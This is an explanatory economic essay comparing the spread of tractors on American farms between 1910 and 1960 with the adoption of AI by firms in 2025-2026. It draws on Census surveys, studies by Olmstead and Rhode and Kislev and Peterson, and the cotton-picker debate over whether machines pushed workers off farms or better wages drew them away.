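The model closely reproduces the rise in tractor numbers, including the slow start and the later acceleration. The two economists ensured part of this fit by choosing some values to match the data for 1910 and 1960 and adjusting overall farm productivity so that farm output matched the data every year. The real tests are the path between those dates and two results they didn't try to match, farm employment and land prices, which have correlations of 0.73 and 0.67 with the actual figures. The model does less well on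 horses, which disappear faster after 1940 than they did on real farms.

When Manuelli and Seshadri hold wages at their 1910 level, their model produces about 30 percent too few tractors in the late 1950s. When they hold tractor quality at its 1910 level instead, it produces far too few. These experiments suggest that quality mattered at least as much as wages, although Manuelli and Seshadri describe wages as the more important cause. Gross adds that a single national measure of quality hides the main difficulty, since the same tractor could be excellent in a Kansas wheat field and nearly useless in Iowa corn.

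### Cheaper horses

Tractors also made it cheaper to keep using horses. Horses work for many years, so when some farmers switched to tractors, the horses they no longer needed stayed on the market and the price fell. Olmstead and Rhode found that the inflation-adjusted price of a mature horse fell by more than half between 1915 and 1925. Feed, the largest cost of using horses, also became cheaper because tractors increased the supply of crops.

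Horse prices fell even where few farms had tractors. In Kentucky, Tennessee, Alabama and Mississippi, only 1.3 percent of farms had one in 1925, but horse prices there had halved since 1920 because northern farms and cities were giving up their animals. Caterpillar dealers in California took horses as trade-ins and shipped them to the South to reduce California's supply.

In the invented wheat market, a horse farm spends $0.90 a bushel and loses $100 a year once tractors have pushed the price of wheat down to $0.80. If $0.20 of that $0.90 goes on horses and feed, and this cost halves, the farm spends $0.80 a bushel and breaks even. A farmer who grows his own feed would save less cash, and one who also sells feed would earn less from it.

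Horse breeders anticipated the decline in demand for horses. Olmstead and Rhode measure the incentive to breed with "Dobbin's q", the price of a grown horse divided by the cost of raising one. The name is a pun on Tobin's q, a ratio economists use to judge whether a new factory is worth building. If a grown horse sells for $90 and costs $120 to raise, the ratio is 0.75, and it is cheaper to buy a horse than to raise one. A lasting 10 percent drop in the ratio reduced the number of colts, relative to the herd, by about 7 to 9 percent.

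By 1931 breeders were producing about half the colts farms needed to replace the animals they were losing. The average age of horses and mules rose from about 9 years in 1923 to more than 12 in 1935. Farmers who kept horses were relying on animals bred years earlier, so this protection couldn't last much longer than the animals.

Manuelli and Seshadri think this mattered less. When they fix horse prices at their 1910 level, adoption in their model hardly changes, because buying the animal was a small part of the cost of using it. They are probably right about horse prices. But Olmstead and Rhode's argument also depends on cheaper feed, and fixing horse prices alone doesn't test that.

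### How many firms use AI

The best official figures on AI use come from the US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which runs every two weeks and covers businesses other than farms. According to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, the share of American firms that had used AI in the previous two weeks rose from 17.3 percent in mid-November 2025 to 24.6 percent in early October 2026.

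The Census Bureau has changed its question twice, which makes comparisons over longer periods risky, as Willison (2026) shows in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*. Until November 2025 the Bureau asked whether a firm used AI in "producing goods or services", and about 12 percent of the largest firms said yes that September. It then began asking about any business function, and by February 2026 the figure was around 30 percent. Much of that increase probably came from the new wording. Since October 19, 2026, following an executive order, the Bureau has asked about "Super Intelligence", with a note that this was previously called AI. The latest figure with that wording is 25.0 percent.

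Large firms are more likely than small ones to use AI, just as large farms were more likely to use tractors. In Willison's averages of six surveys ending in early October 2026, 40.7 percent of firms with at least 250 employees used AI, compared with 27.9 percent of those with 50 to 99. But use was slightly higher among firms with one to four employees, at 23.3 percent, than among those with five to nine. A firm can buy AI for one person at a time, whereas a farmer had to buy a whole tractor however little land he had.

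Other surveys give very different numbers, partly because they count different things:

| What the figure counts | Date | Result |
|---|---|---|
| US firms that used AI in the last two weeks | October 2026 | 24.6% |
| The same question, weighted by number of employees | November 2025 to January 2026 | 32% |
| Share of US workers whose firm has adopted AI, according to executives | November 2025 | 78% |
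| US businesses in a payments sample that paid for AI that month | September 2026 | 55.9% |
| US workers who use generative AI for work | November 2025 | 41% |
| US workers who used it for work at least once in the last week | November 2025 | 35% |
| US workers who used it for work daily in the last week | November 2025 | 12% |

The figures for workers and the 78 percent come from *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen 2026), a Federal Reserve note. Allen attributes much of the gap between surveys to firm size. About 57 percent of American firms have fewer than five employees, while those with at least 250 make up less than 1 percent of firms but employ 56 percent of workers. A survey that counts firms therefore gives a lower number than one that counts their workers.

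But firm size can't be the main reason for the gap. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), which draws on the Census data, finds that weighting firms by employment raises the measured rate of AI use from 18 to 32 percent, still far below the 78 percent that executives reported at about the same time. The rest of the gap must come mostly from who answers and what they count as use. Allen suggests that executives may now feel pressure to report using AI, and that the Bureau's respondents may think only of substantial uses.

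The payments figure comes from Ramp, a company that handles business spending. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) describes it as more than half of all businesses, but Benaich's *AI adoption in 2026* (2026) notes that it covers only businesses in Ramp's transaction data. Benaich also reports a McKinsey survey in which nearly nine in ten respondents said their organizations regularly used AI. More than a third of the respondents worked for organizations with over $1 billion in revenue, so the result is weak evidence about a typical firm.

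The Census figure is the closest match to "farms with a tractor", and by that measure AI in late 2026 is about where the tractor was in 1940. AI is also spreading faster. Its use rose by 7.3 percentage points in under eleven months, while tractor ownership rose by about 3.3 points a year at its fastest, in the early 1950s.

But owning a tractor in 1940 usually meant using it for much of the year's heaviest work, while a firm counts as an AI user if someone there used it once in two weeks. No survey measures AI's share of all work the way the draft-power figures measure the tractor's share of pulling capacity, but time spent using AI gives a rough idea. In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. The executives used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week, less than 4 percent of a 40-hour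 week. Hours of use will increasingly understate AI's contribution as people give it long tasks to do on its own.

### Do the tractor's delays apply to AI?

In the Census study, Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) report that 57 percent of firms with AI use it in no more than three business functions, most often sales and marketing. Firms seldom use it in production, distribution or sourcing. Writing and editing are workers' most common uses of generative AI, at 85 percent. A trucking company that uses AI to write advertisements but not to drive is in a position like the corn farmer's in 1922. It has little to refuse, because the technology can't yet do most of the company's work.

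This limit will probably lift faster for AI than it did for tractors. Farmers who bought a Fordson couldn't turn it into a Farmall, and Gross finds that in 1940 farms in wheat counties were much more likely to be using tractors built before 1930. An AI developer can give all its customers a better model on the same day. The need for new equipment may still slow AI's spread in physical work, since even a better model needs a robot to load a truck.

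Manuelli and Seshadri describe another reason for delay. A farmer who expects much better tractors in a few years has reason to wait, because the one he buys today will soon lose its value. This reason is weaker for AI, because a firm that pays by the month can switch to the next model without owning an outdated one. But the firm can still lose the money it spent building its procedures around the old model.

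Cheap labor is also less of an obstacle to AI. Tractors replaced some of the worst-paid work in the country, while AI is spreading first where labor is expensive. According to Allen, about 33 percent of firms in professional services and 30 percent in finance used AI at the end of 2025. These two industries have the highest output per employee of the service industries he compares. This fits the wage explanation, but lawyers and bankers also spend much of their time on documents, which AI handles well, so the pattern doesn't show which cause matters more.

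Falling wages might protect firms that don't adopt AI, as cheaper horses and feed protected farmers who didn't buy tractors. If some advertising agencies start using AI and need fewer copywriters, some of those who lose work may accept lower pay elsewhere, which would reduce costs for agencies that still rely on people. The agencies using AI would save less, because they would have only a few copywriters left to pay.

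The protection would be weaker and more uneven than it was on farms. Unlike horses, copywriters can move to other work, and contracts and minimum-wage laws limit how far their pay can fall. If pay did fall far, fewer people would train for the job, much as breeders stopped raising colts, and experienced writers would eventually become scarce. A freelance transcriber who works without AI would get no protection, because the falling pay is her own income. Firms may not have seen much of this effect yet, since only 2 percent reported AI-related job cuts in the Census study.

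### The case for slow diffusion

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan and his co-author Sayash Kapoor expect AI's transformative effects on the economy to unfold "over decades". They class AI as a "normal technology", along with electricity and the internet.

Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* sets out Narayanan and Kapoor's reasoning as a series of steps. Researchers invent new methods, companies build products with them, and people and firms choose to use the products. Organizations, laws and habits then change to make use of them. Narayanan and Kapoor use "diffusion" only for that last step, a narrower meaning than the spread of a technology through an industry. Narayanan told the publisher Tim O'Reilly that the pace of adoption, unlike that of technical advances, depends on how fast people can change their behavior and organizations can work out new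 business models.

The tractor fits this account well. Engineers improved the machine step by step, and farmers developed markets for hired tractor work and rented land, which helped many of them use a tractor profitably.

The 2026 data support Narayanan and Kapoor's view that most firms have changed little so far. Nine in ten executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues said AI had not affected employment or productivity at their firms over the previous three years. In the Census study, 66 percent of firms with AI used it only to help with tasks that people still do. Of the firms that had replaced tasks with AI, 71 percent had replaced only a few.

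The data fit less well with the idea that the decision to use AI must itself be slow. AI use among American firms grew by about two fifths in under a year. This growth was in line with firms' plans. Around the start of 2026, they expected use to reach 22 percent within six months, and by late July it was 21.8 percent.

Even *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens's critique of Narayanan and Kapoor, grants that AI spreads slowly where mistakes can hurt people. Yet in early October, 27.6 percent of health care and social assistance businesses used AI, three percentage points more than businesses in general. They may use it to write notes or schedule appointments but not to treat patients, in which case adoption is slow in the dangerous work.

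The survey of executives may not mean that AI's effects will take decades. It came out in February 2026 and asked about the previous three years, when AI systems could do much less. Ownership figures can also lag behind a change that is well under way, as they did with tractors. By the mid-1920s, when about 7 percent of farms had a tractor, horses already made up only 15 to 30 percent of the new power that farmers were adding.

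### Why firms say they adopt

A firm can believe that AI adoption is inevitable and still adopt it for an ordinary reason, such as saving time on invoices. The UK Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (2026) covers firms' main reasons for adopting AI and the view that adoption is inevitable under separate headings. This separation is useful because a firm that cites efficiency may mean earning a higher profit or keeping up with a cheaper rival, and only the second is evidence that competition forced it to adopt AI.

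*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* finds that workers sometimes start using AI before their firm formally adopts it, and that employees use AI for their work in 23 percent of firms, compared with the 18 percent of firms that use it in a business function. An employee who tries a chatbot to finish a report sooner is probably not responding to a rival's prices.

The survey by Yotzov and colleagues found that 69 percent of firms used AI, although most executives had seen no effect on productivity. Many of these firms must therefore be using AI because they expect it to pay off later, because it costs little to try, or because they fear falling behind rivals that use it. The survey can't separate these motives. But if AI has not yet made most of its users more productive, few firms without it can have lost much business to rivals that used it to cut costs.

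The same executives expect larger effects over the next three years, predicting on average that AI will raise productivity at their firms by 1.4 percent and output by 0.8 percent. In the invented wheat market with an elasticity of -0.5, an extra 0.8 percent of output would lower the price by about 1.6 percent. A horse farmer's yearly profit would fall from $100 to $84, whereas the spread of tractors turned it into a $100 loss. But an average across whole economies can hide much larger effects in a single trade. A translation agency, for example, may already face a price cut far bigger than 1.6 percent.

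## What happened to farms that did not mechanize

In 1940, 53 percent of American farms had horses or mules and no tractor. By 1954 only 17 percent did, according to census figures that Olmstead and Rhode collected. The share was 5 percent in the states from Minnesota and the Dakotas down to Missouri and Kansas, but still 34 percent in Kentucky, Tennessee, Alabama and Mississippi.

These figures don't show what became of the other farmers. Some had bought a tractor, some had sold their animals and hired a neighbor's tractor, and some had quit. Separating these groups would require following individual farms from one census to the next, and Olmstead and Rhode know of no comprehensive records that would allow it. The evidence on non-adopters is therefore indirect and comes mostly from farm sizes and records of foreclosures and sales.

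### Bigger farms and more tractors

A tractor pays better on a large farm, because the owner can spread its price over more acres. It also lets a farmer work more land, which gives him a reason to expand. A 1916 study in Illinois found that about a third of the owners who called their tractors profitable had added land, on average about 120 acres. In North and South Dakota, 44 percent of adopters had added land, on average 139 acres. Some may have taken over land from a neighbor who was retiring anyway, so an expansion didn't necessarily push someone out.

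Because farm size and tractors affect each other, a simple comparison would be misleading. If states with large farms have many tractors, the reason could be that large farms buy tractors, that tractors make farms grow, or both. Olmstead and Rhode therefore estimated two equations together, using data on 48 states in eight years between 1920 and 1959:

$$\text{Scale} = a \cdot \text{Tractor} + \text{other influences on farm size}$$

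$$\text{Tractor} = b \cdot \text{Scale} + \text{other influences on adoption}$$

Scale is the logarithm of harvested cropland per farm. Tractor is the logarithm of the ratio of farms with a tractor to farms without one.

To separate the effect of tractors on farm size from the effect of farm size on tractor adoption, Olmstead and Rhode needed some variables that directly affect only tractor ownership and others that directly affect only farm size. Cheap gasoline, for example, makes a tractor more attractive but gives a farmer no separate reason to want more land, so if farms are larger where gasoline is cheap, tractors are the likely explanation. To estimate the effect of tractors on farm size, they used the price of gasoline and the yearly cost of a tractor, both relative to farm wages. To estimate the effect of farm size on adoption, they used the cost of land relative to wages and the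 date each state was settled, since states settled later tended to have larger farms. They also controlled for the share of cropland in grains such as wheat and oats, regional differences, and nationwide changes in each year.

They found that cropland per farm and tractor ownership each increased the other. They estimate $b$ at about 0.80, so 10 percent more cropland per farm raises the odds of having a tractor by about 8 percent. In a state where 25 percent of farms had tractors, that would raise the share to about 26.5 percent. They estimate $a$ at about 0.24, so if the share of farms with tractors rises from 25 to 40 percent, which doubles the odds, cropland per farm rises by about 18 percent.

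Together, the two estimates imply a weak feedback loop. If something makes farms 1 percent larger, the odds of having a tractor rise by 0.8 percent, which makes farms another 0.19 percent larger. Each further round is smaller, and the total growth comes to about 1.24 percent. The loop therefore adds about a quarter to the initial growth, far too little to leave all the land with a few giant farms.

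Olmstead and Rhode call the choice of these variables a matter of economic judgment. Using settlement dates would give misleading results if states settled late also suited tractors for another reason, such as flatter land, although controlling for region should partly correct for this.

The estimates also explain differences between states better than they explain the national trend. Growth in farm size accounts for only about 8 percent of the rise in the odds between 1920 and 1960, and the fall in tractor and fuel prices relative to wages accounts for another 22 percent. Most of the rest probably reflects better machines and the spread of information about them. For the reverse effect, on farm size, applying the 0.24 to the whole national rise in the odds would predict that cropland per farm nearly tripled, but it grew by about half.

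### Almost a million missing farms

Olmstead and Rhode also estimated how many more farms the country would have had in 1960 without the tractor. They started from the government's estimate that tractors were saving about 1.7 billion hours of work a year by 1944. The government made no such estimate for later years, so they made their own. They assumed that tractors accounted for three quarters of the further time that farmers saved on work before the harvest, and for none of the time saved on the harvest itself, because new harvesting machines were spreading too. Adding the time that farmers no longer spent on animals gave another 1.74 billion hours. The remaining steps turn hours into workers and workers into farms:

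$$\frac{3.44\text{ billion hours}}{2{,}000\text{ hours per worker}} = 1.72\text{ million workers}$$

$$\frac{1.72\text{ million workers}}{1.8\text{ workers per farm}} \approx 956{,}000\text{ farms}$$

If these extra farms had shared the same total area, the average farm in 1960 would have had 239 acres instead of 297. By this estimate, the tractor accounts for 37 percent of the growth in average farm size between 1910 and 1960.

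Olmstead and Rhode describe 956,000 as a minimum, and some of their assumptions make the number low. In most years the average farm worker worked between 1,640 and 1,790 hours, fewer than they assumed, so the same hours represent more people. They also considered crediting the tractor with all the time saved before the harvest and a quarter of the time saved during it, which would raise the total to about 1.2 million farms.

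The estimate also assumes that farms without tractors would have had 1.8 workers each. This is plausible, because the number of workers per farm stayed between 1.7 and 2.1 from 1910 to 1960 while much else about farming changed. It is less plausible that all 1.72 million workers would have stayed on farms to do the work with horses while wages in town were rising. If many had left, the country would have had fewer small farms even without the tractor, and perhaps less farmed land.

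The 956,000 also includes farms whose owners bought a tractor and later sold out, and farms that nobody ever started, so it is not a count of farms that refused tractors and failed. Teigen points to a similar pattern with hybrid corn. Half of all farms that grew corn in 1959, more than a million, stopped growing it within five years. The hybrid had already finished spreading, so few of them can have stopped because they lacked it.

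### Farm size and the price of a farmer's time

*Relative Prices, Technology, and Farm Size* (Kislev and Peterson, 1980) attributes the growth of farms mainly to what farmers could earn in town. In the model, a family supplies a fixed amount of labor, and its machinery determines how much land it can work. If the family and its machines can do $M$ units of work and each acre needs $m$ units, the farm will have $A = M/m$ acres.

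If wages in town rise while the cost of machinery stays the same, some families leave for better-paid jobs. Those who stay want to earn as much as they could in town, so they buy more machinery and take over the land of those who left. Farms therefore grow even without new inventions or any special advantage to being large.

The record from 1930 to 1970 fits this description fairly well. The average farm grew from 157 acres to 374, but labor per farm hardly changed. Manufacturing wages almost tripled relative to the price of hired machine work. About three quarters of that change came from higher wages and the rest from cheaper machine work.

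How much the change in prices explains depends on how readily farmers replace labor with machinery. Kislev and Peterson estimate that when labor becomes 1 percent more expensive relative to machinery, farmers use about 1.8 percent more machinery per worker. At that rate, prices explain 92 percent of the growth in machinery per worker, and this growth explains about 73 percent of the growth in acres per farm. Other economists had put the response at about 1 percent, which would mean prices explain only about half of the growth in machinery.

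Kislev and Peterson's theory can be tested on the 1970s, when machine work became more expensive relative to wages. In 1980 they wrote that this should eventually stop farms from growing. In *Economies of Scale in Agriculture* (1991) they reported that it had, citing an average farm size of 440 acres in both 1974 and 1982. But their figures also show that the average grew from 389 to 440 acres between 1969 and 1974, while wages fell by about a third relative to machine costs. Farmers may have reacted late, but a theory that allows for delays of several years is harder to test.

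Kislev and Peterson reject the common assumption that farms grew because large farms produce more cheaply. If that were the reason, they argue, huge "food factories" would have taken over the industry. Instead, families still ran most farms, and the share of farmers who worked at least 100 days a year off the farm nearly doubled between 1949 and 1969. Large farms had also failed before. In the late nineteenth century, some of the "bonanza farms" in the Red River Valley of the North covered more than 20,000 acres and relied on hired workers. Their owners sold them off as family farms in the early twentieth century.

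If Kislev and Peterson are right, a farm didn't have to close just because it was small. But a farmer who still used horses was at a disadvantage, because his costs were higher without a tractor. The tractor also still mattered, because farmers could respond to higher wages by buying machinery only if useful machinery was for sale.

Teigen objects that Kislev and Peterson did not explain changes in the number of farms. If the total area of farmland is fixed, larger farms must mean fewer farms, but this does not explain which farmers quit or whether they have a choice.

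### How farmers left

A quarter of American farms disappeared in the 1950s and another quarter in the 1960s. The historian Sally Clarke (1992), in *"Innovation" in U.S. Agriculture*, asks why this caused so little financial distress. From 1946 through the 1970s, lenders foreclosed on only about two farms in a thousand each year, while owners sold about 30 in a thousand in what the Department of Agriculture called voluntary sales. Land prices were rising, so an owner who quit farming could often sell at a profit.

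Clarke gives much of the credit to government programs that began in the 1930s. Adjusted for inflation, the prices of corn, cotton and wheat fell by more than 40 percent in the 25 years after the Second World War, but price supports kept them from collapsing suddenly. In the 1950s the supports raised prices by 15 to 50 percent. Federal lenders also pushed private lenders to offer longer and cheaper loans, and the farmers who expanded used them heavily. Total farm debt, adjusted for inflation, tripled between 1946 and 1970.

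In Teigen's simulation, government support delays farm closures but cannot prevent them. It also encourages more farms to switch to the new technology than the market can sustain, and some of these farms pay for the switch and then close. Teigen calculates that paying farmers to leave farming would have cost less than a third as much as the programs of the time.

Some farmers whose sales were counted as voluntary may also have sold under financial pressure, before the bank had any reason to foreclose. In surveys between 1962 and 1968, bankers expected 3 to 4 percent of their farm borrowers to go out of business each year because of such pressure. In 1965, about three quarters of the farms they expected to close had gross incomes below $10,000. Bankers often blamed a squeeze between prices and costs, and said that small farms couldn't build up the capital they needed for land or machinery.

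Tenants don't appear in the foreclosure figures because they didn't own farms that banks could foreclose on. Clarke notes that landowners often forced tenants off the land, especially in the South, and she declines to guess how they fared afterward.

Before the Second World War, farmers had left farming under much worse conditions. In *Farm Foreclosures in the United States During the Interwar Period*, Lee Alston (1983) reports that foreclosures were higher in the 1920s and 1930s than at any time before or since. Alston traces them to low farm earnings, optimistic expansion during the First World War, and mortgage debt. These problems could affect farmers with or without tractors. The Horse Association of America blamed tractors for many of the bankruptcies of the early 1920s, arguing that farmers who had once raised their own draft animals and feed now had to buy machines and fuel.

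Olmstead and Rhode doubt that this dependence was serious. In 1955 tractors accounted for only about 6 percent of what farmers spent on production and living. But they think tractors did harm farmers by freeing land that had fed horses to produce food for people, which "almost surely" lowered crop and livestock prices and added to the upheavals between the wars. Such a fall in prices is an example of the treadmill.

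### Farms without a successor

A farm can also disappear because its owner retires and nobody takes over. The best data on this come from after the tractor had spread. Gale and Henderson, in *Estimating Entry and Exit of U.S. Farms*, estimate that about 105,000 farmers a year quit between 1978 and 1982, and about 106,000 a year between 1982 and 1987. Departures barely rose in the second period despite a farm debt crisis. The number of farms fell much faster because the number of people who started farming dropped from about 101,000 a year to 75,000.

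The drop was steepest among the young. The number of new full-time farmers under 25 fell by half, and the number aged 25 to 34 fell by 30 percent. Smaller farm families explain only part of the decline, since the number of men aged 27 to 34 who had grown up on farms fell by just 8.5 percent. *Why Did the Number of Young Farm Entrants Decline?* (Gale, 1993) finds that fewer young people started farming in states with better jobs outside agriculture, and that more started when crop prices were high and land and loans were cheap.

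*Understanding U.S. Farm Exits*, from USDA's Economic Research Service, reports that the number of farms fell by 4.5 million between 1935 and 1974 and then stayed fairly stable, although many farms continued to open and close. Between 1992 and 1997, about 717,000 farms closed and 704,000 opened. Age also matters among those who leave. From 1978 to 1997, the Economic Research Service found, 12 to 13 percent of farms run by people aged 65 or older closed each year. Even among the largest farms, 6 or 7 percent did.

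If farmers in the 1950s behaved similarly, competition may have ended many farms without forcing the farmers to quit. A man of 60 with paid-off land and a team of horses could accept a low income until he retired. His son could compare that income with a factory wage and decide not to take over. A neighbor with a tractor would then buy the land, and the farm would disappear without a foreclosure or a sale under pressure.

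Production has continued to concentrate in fewer and larger farms long after tractors became standard, so a refusal to buy tractors is unlikely to explain why farms are closing now. Nunes (2019), in *U.S. agriculture in need of a youth movement*, reports from the Department of Agriculture's 2017 census that the 4 percent of farms that sold at least $1 million a year accounted for 69 percent of sales. The average farmer was 57.5 years old. By 2022 the country had about 1.9 million farms, 142,000 fewer than five years earlier, according to North Dakota Living's *How will baby boomer ag retirements impact heartland*.

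### Hiring a neighbor's tractor

A farmer could use a tractor without owning one by paying a neighbor or contractor to bring one, which was known as custom work. Olmstead and Rhode report that custom work made up about 44 percent of the plowing done by gasoline tractors in the western United States and Canada between 1905 and 1909. Tractor owners with small farms were especially likely to offer it, because their own fields didn't provide enough work for the machine to pay for itself.

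In 1940, having neither a tractor nor draft animals was most common among the farms with the smallest output. Some of these farms may not have hired a contractor, since they probably grew little that needed plowing.

Contractors also began to do hired work with machines too large for an ordinary farm to use fully, such as combine harvesters and cotton pickers. A small farmer could therefore get much of the saving without the debt. But he gave up some control over timing, and if the contractor came late to plow or harvest, he could lose part of the crop.

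Ownership figures overstated how many farmers were holding out against the tractor, and surveys of AI use may likewise overstate how many firms are holding out against AI. A shop that sends its books to an accountant who uses AI benefits from the technology, but its owner could truthfully tell the Census Bureau that the shop doesn't use it.

### How many farms did competition force out?

The number of farms fell by a quarter in the 1950s, a net loss of about 28 in a thousand each year. Foreclosures ran at about two in a thousand a year. Even if every foreclosure had closed a farm for good, they would explain only about 7 percent of the decline.

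The bankers' surveys suggest a far larger number. Bankers expected 3 to 4 percent of borrowers to quit each year under financial pressure, or 30 to 40 in a thousand, which is more than the whole net decline. But these figures are expectations, and they cover only farmers with loans in the 1960s. The net decline also understates total departures, because new farmers replaced some of those who left.

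Most landowners who quit farming after 1945 sold while land was gaining value. The saying that the last farmer to buy a tractor goes broke is therefore wrong about most of them, though it is closer to the truth if it only means that their incomes fell until farming was no longer worth it.

Rivals' machines caused only part of that fall, because wages were rising too. Even a farmer with a tractor could fail if he had too little land or too much debt. None of these records show which farms closed because they lacked a tractor. A cautious reading is that competition ruined few landowners but left many poorer than they would have been in another job. Tenants had less protection and probably less choice.

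### Do firms that use AI pull ahead?

If competition is already forcing firms to adopt AI, the firms that use it should be growing faster than those that don't, taking their customers or staying in business longer. BIAC's *Artificial Intelligence and Competitive Dynamics in Downstream Markets* (2025) collects some of the evidence. BIAC represents business at the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, and wrote the paper to advise competition regulators.

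Its figures on gains from AI come from Stanford University's 2025 AI report. Among organizations that used AI in service operations, 49 percent reported lower costs, and most companies that reported savings put them below 10 percent. Among those that used it in marketing and sales, 71 percent reported higher revenue, and the most common increase was less than 5 percent. These answers describe 2024, when AI could do much less than it can now. They also leave out firms that didn't use AI, which may have cut costs or raised revenue too.

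A gain in revenue also does not show that rivals lost anything. A furniture store that uses AI to write better advertisements may win customers from a competitor or persuade people to buy furniture they would not otherwise have bought.

BIAC also cites a survey in which top-performing companies were twice as likely as others to get value from AI, and presents this as a sign of AI's benefits. But companies that were already well run may be better at using AI. Large firms also adopt AI sooner, so comparing users with non-users partly means comparing large firms with small ones.

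Kislev and Peterson describe the same problem in research on farm size. Studies had suggested that a farm using 1 percent more of every input would produce about 1.3 percent more, which made large farms look more efficient. But better managers tend to run larger farms, so the apparent advantage of size may have come from good management. Comparing each farm with itself over time removes any lasting difference in skill. In six earlier studies that did this, the estimate fell below 1 percent, so larger farms no longer looked more efficient.

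A similar check could change estimates of how much AI adds to firms' growth. Suppose firms that use AI grow by 8 percent a year and other firms by 3 percent, a gap of five points. If the AI users were already growing by 7 percent before they adopted it, while the others grew by 3 percent, AI has probably added only about one point. The figures BIAC cites don't include this kind of comparison, so they can't separate the effect of AI from the strength of the firms that adopted it first.

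BIAC warns that firms without AI risk falling behind rivals who "may establish lasting advantages", but it also tells regulators that it would be premature to assume AI will concentrate markets or shut competitors out. These conclusions are hard to reconcile. The second suits BIAC's members, who would rather avoid new rules, but it is also the more careful reading of the evidence. Olmstead and Rhode found that larger farms adopted tractors sooner and that adoption then made farms larger. For AI, BIAC documents only that larger firms adopt sooner, not that adoption makes them larger.

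AI's effects on which firms survive will take longer to detect. A firm that began using generative AI in 2024 has had about two years to outlast its rivals. Even when American farms were disappearing fastest, their number fell by less than 3 percent a year, and many businesses close every year for reasons unrelated to technology.

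## Whether machines pushed workers out or better wages drew them away

Workers may have left the cotton fields for either of two reasons. Landowners may have bought machines and told them to leave, which is the push explanation. Or the workers may have left for better-paid jobs, and landowners bought machines because they couldn't replace them, which is the pull explanation.

Competition's role in mechanization depends on whether machines pushed workers out or better wages drew them away. A grower whose pickers left for factory jobs in Chicago would have lost them even if no other grower owned a machine. A grower who still has plenty of workers may mechanize because the machine is cheaper than hand picking, or because other growers' machines have lowered the price of cotton. Of these reasons, only the lower cotton price fits the claim that rivals' adoption forces everyone else to adopt.

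Peterson and Kislev (1981) argue in *The Cotton Harvester in Retrospect* that the answer also affects who is responsible for the social costs of people leaving farms. If machines pushed them out, the research institutions and companies behind the machines share responsibility, but if better wages drew them away, those institutions were only responding to the market.

### How much labor the tractor saved

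Olmstead and Rhode estimate that by 1960 the tractor was saving labor equal to 1.72 million full-time workers. This is 27.3 percent of the fall in farm employment since 1910, which implies a total fall of about 6.3 million workers. Their more generous calculation attributes more of the time saved after 1944 to the tractor, which raises its share to about 35 percent.

Other machines account for much of the rest. Cars and trucks were saving farmers 1.5 billion hours a year by 1944, nearly as many as the 1.7 billion that tractors saved. The estimate also leaves out 1.1 billion hours a year that farmers no longer spent growing feed for horses.

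But a tractor can save labor without putting anyone out of work. Suppose a farmer's two sons take factory jobs and he buys a tractor to do their plowing. The tractor saves the work of two people and displaces nobody. If he instead buys the tractor first and then dismisses two hired men, it saves just as much labor but displaces two people. Government studies from the period found that farmers liked tractors partly because they could finish work on time without depending on hired help, which was often hard to find. The 27.3 percent therefore measures how much work the tractor took over, but not whether anyone still wanted to do that work.

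### The dispute over the cotton picker

Economists have examined cotton most closely in debating whether machines pushed workers out or better wages drew them away. People still picked cotton by hand long after tractors had taken over much of the plowing. In 1948 International Harvester began commercial production of a mechanical cotton picker. Machines picked 6 percent of the crop in 1949, 78 percent in 1964 and all of it by 1972.

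People who lived through the change disagreed about why workers left the farms. Grove and Heinicke (2003), in *Better Opportunities or Worse?*, quote a farm worker, Mae Bertha Carter, who remembered having to leave the farm soon after the mechanical pickers arrived. They also cite researchers who repeatedly heard from Mississippi Delta planters that machines had displaced no one. In 1950 some South Carolina growers bought machines in case they ran short of workers, but kept picking by hand.

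Changes in pay can help test these accounts, because growers have to pay more to keep workers when others leave for better jobs, and pay falls when machines reduce the need for workers. Between 1949 and 1964 the piece rate, which is what growers paid per 100 pounds picked, fell by 31 percent after inflation, which suggests that machines pushed workers out. But Peterson and Kislev point out that yields were rising, so a picker could gather more cotton in an hour. Hourly pay for hired farm workers in the cotton states rose by about 10 percent between the early 1950s and the early 1960s. That fits better with workers leaving for higher wages, although the figure covers all hired farm workers and not just pickers.

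To separate the two effects, Peterson and Kislev estimated two equations together, using data on 12 states from 1949 to 1964. In one equation, growers' demand for pickers depends on hourly pay, the price of cotton, yields and the cost of machine picking. In the other, the supply of pickers depends on hourly pay, manufacturing wages and the number of Mexican contract workers. They found that cheaper machines reduced employment by only 0.28 percent a year, while rising manufacturing wages reduced it by about 11 percent a year. The estimated effect of machine costs was too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

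Peterson and Kislev (1986) moderated this result in the published version of *The Cotton Harvester in Retrospect*, attributing 79 percent of the reduction in hand picking to higher wages elsewhere and 21 percent to cheaper machines. According to Grove and Heinicke, their analysis goes back to 1930. Nobody sold a commercial picker then, so Peterson and Kislev had to construct machine costs for the earlier years from the cost of harvesting wheat.

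Grove and Heinicke returned to the period from 1949 to 1964 and rebuilt the data. Piece rates leave out what growers paid to recruit, transport, house and sometimes feed pickers. Raw cotton also contains seeds and dirt. In 1960 a bale took 1,597 pounds of hand-picked cotton in Arizona but only 1,334 in Mississippi, so the same piece rate bought less usable cotton in Arizona. To measure wages elsewhere, they used a laborer's expected earnings in his own state and in the state where most of its migrants went. They then estimated how each factor affected the amount of cotton picked by hand.

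| Estimate | Period | Cheaper machines | Higher wages elsewhere | Percentage of what |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peterson and Kislev, published version | 1930–64 | 21% | 79% | The two effects combined |
| Donald Holley | 1949–64 | 40% | 60% | The two effects combined |
| Grove and Heinicke, yields affect growers' demand | 1952–64 | 47% | 4% | The whole decline |
| Grove and Heinicke, yields don't affect growers' demand | 1952–64 | 10% | 26% | The whole decline |
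| Grove and Heinicke, single-equation estimates | 1949–64 | 56–65% | None | The whole decline |

Peterson and Kislev's 79 percent comes from comparing wages only with machines. Grove and Heinicke use a similar method and find that wages had almost three times the effect of machines but accounted for only 26 percent of the decline.

The treatment of yields also makes a large difference. The 1986 article assumes that yields affect only how many people are willing to pick, but a heavier crop also means growers need more pickers. Grove and Heinicke are probably right that omitting this hides part of the machines' effect, because machine costs fell while yields rose.

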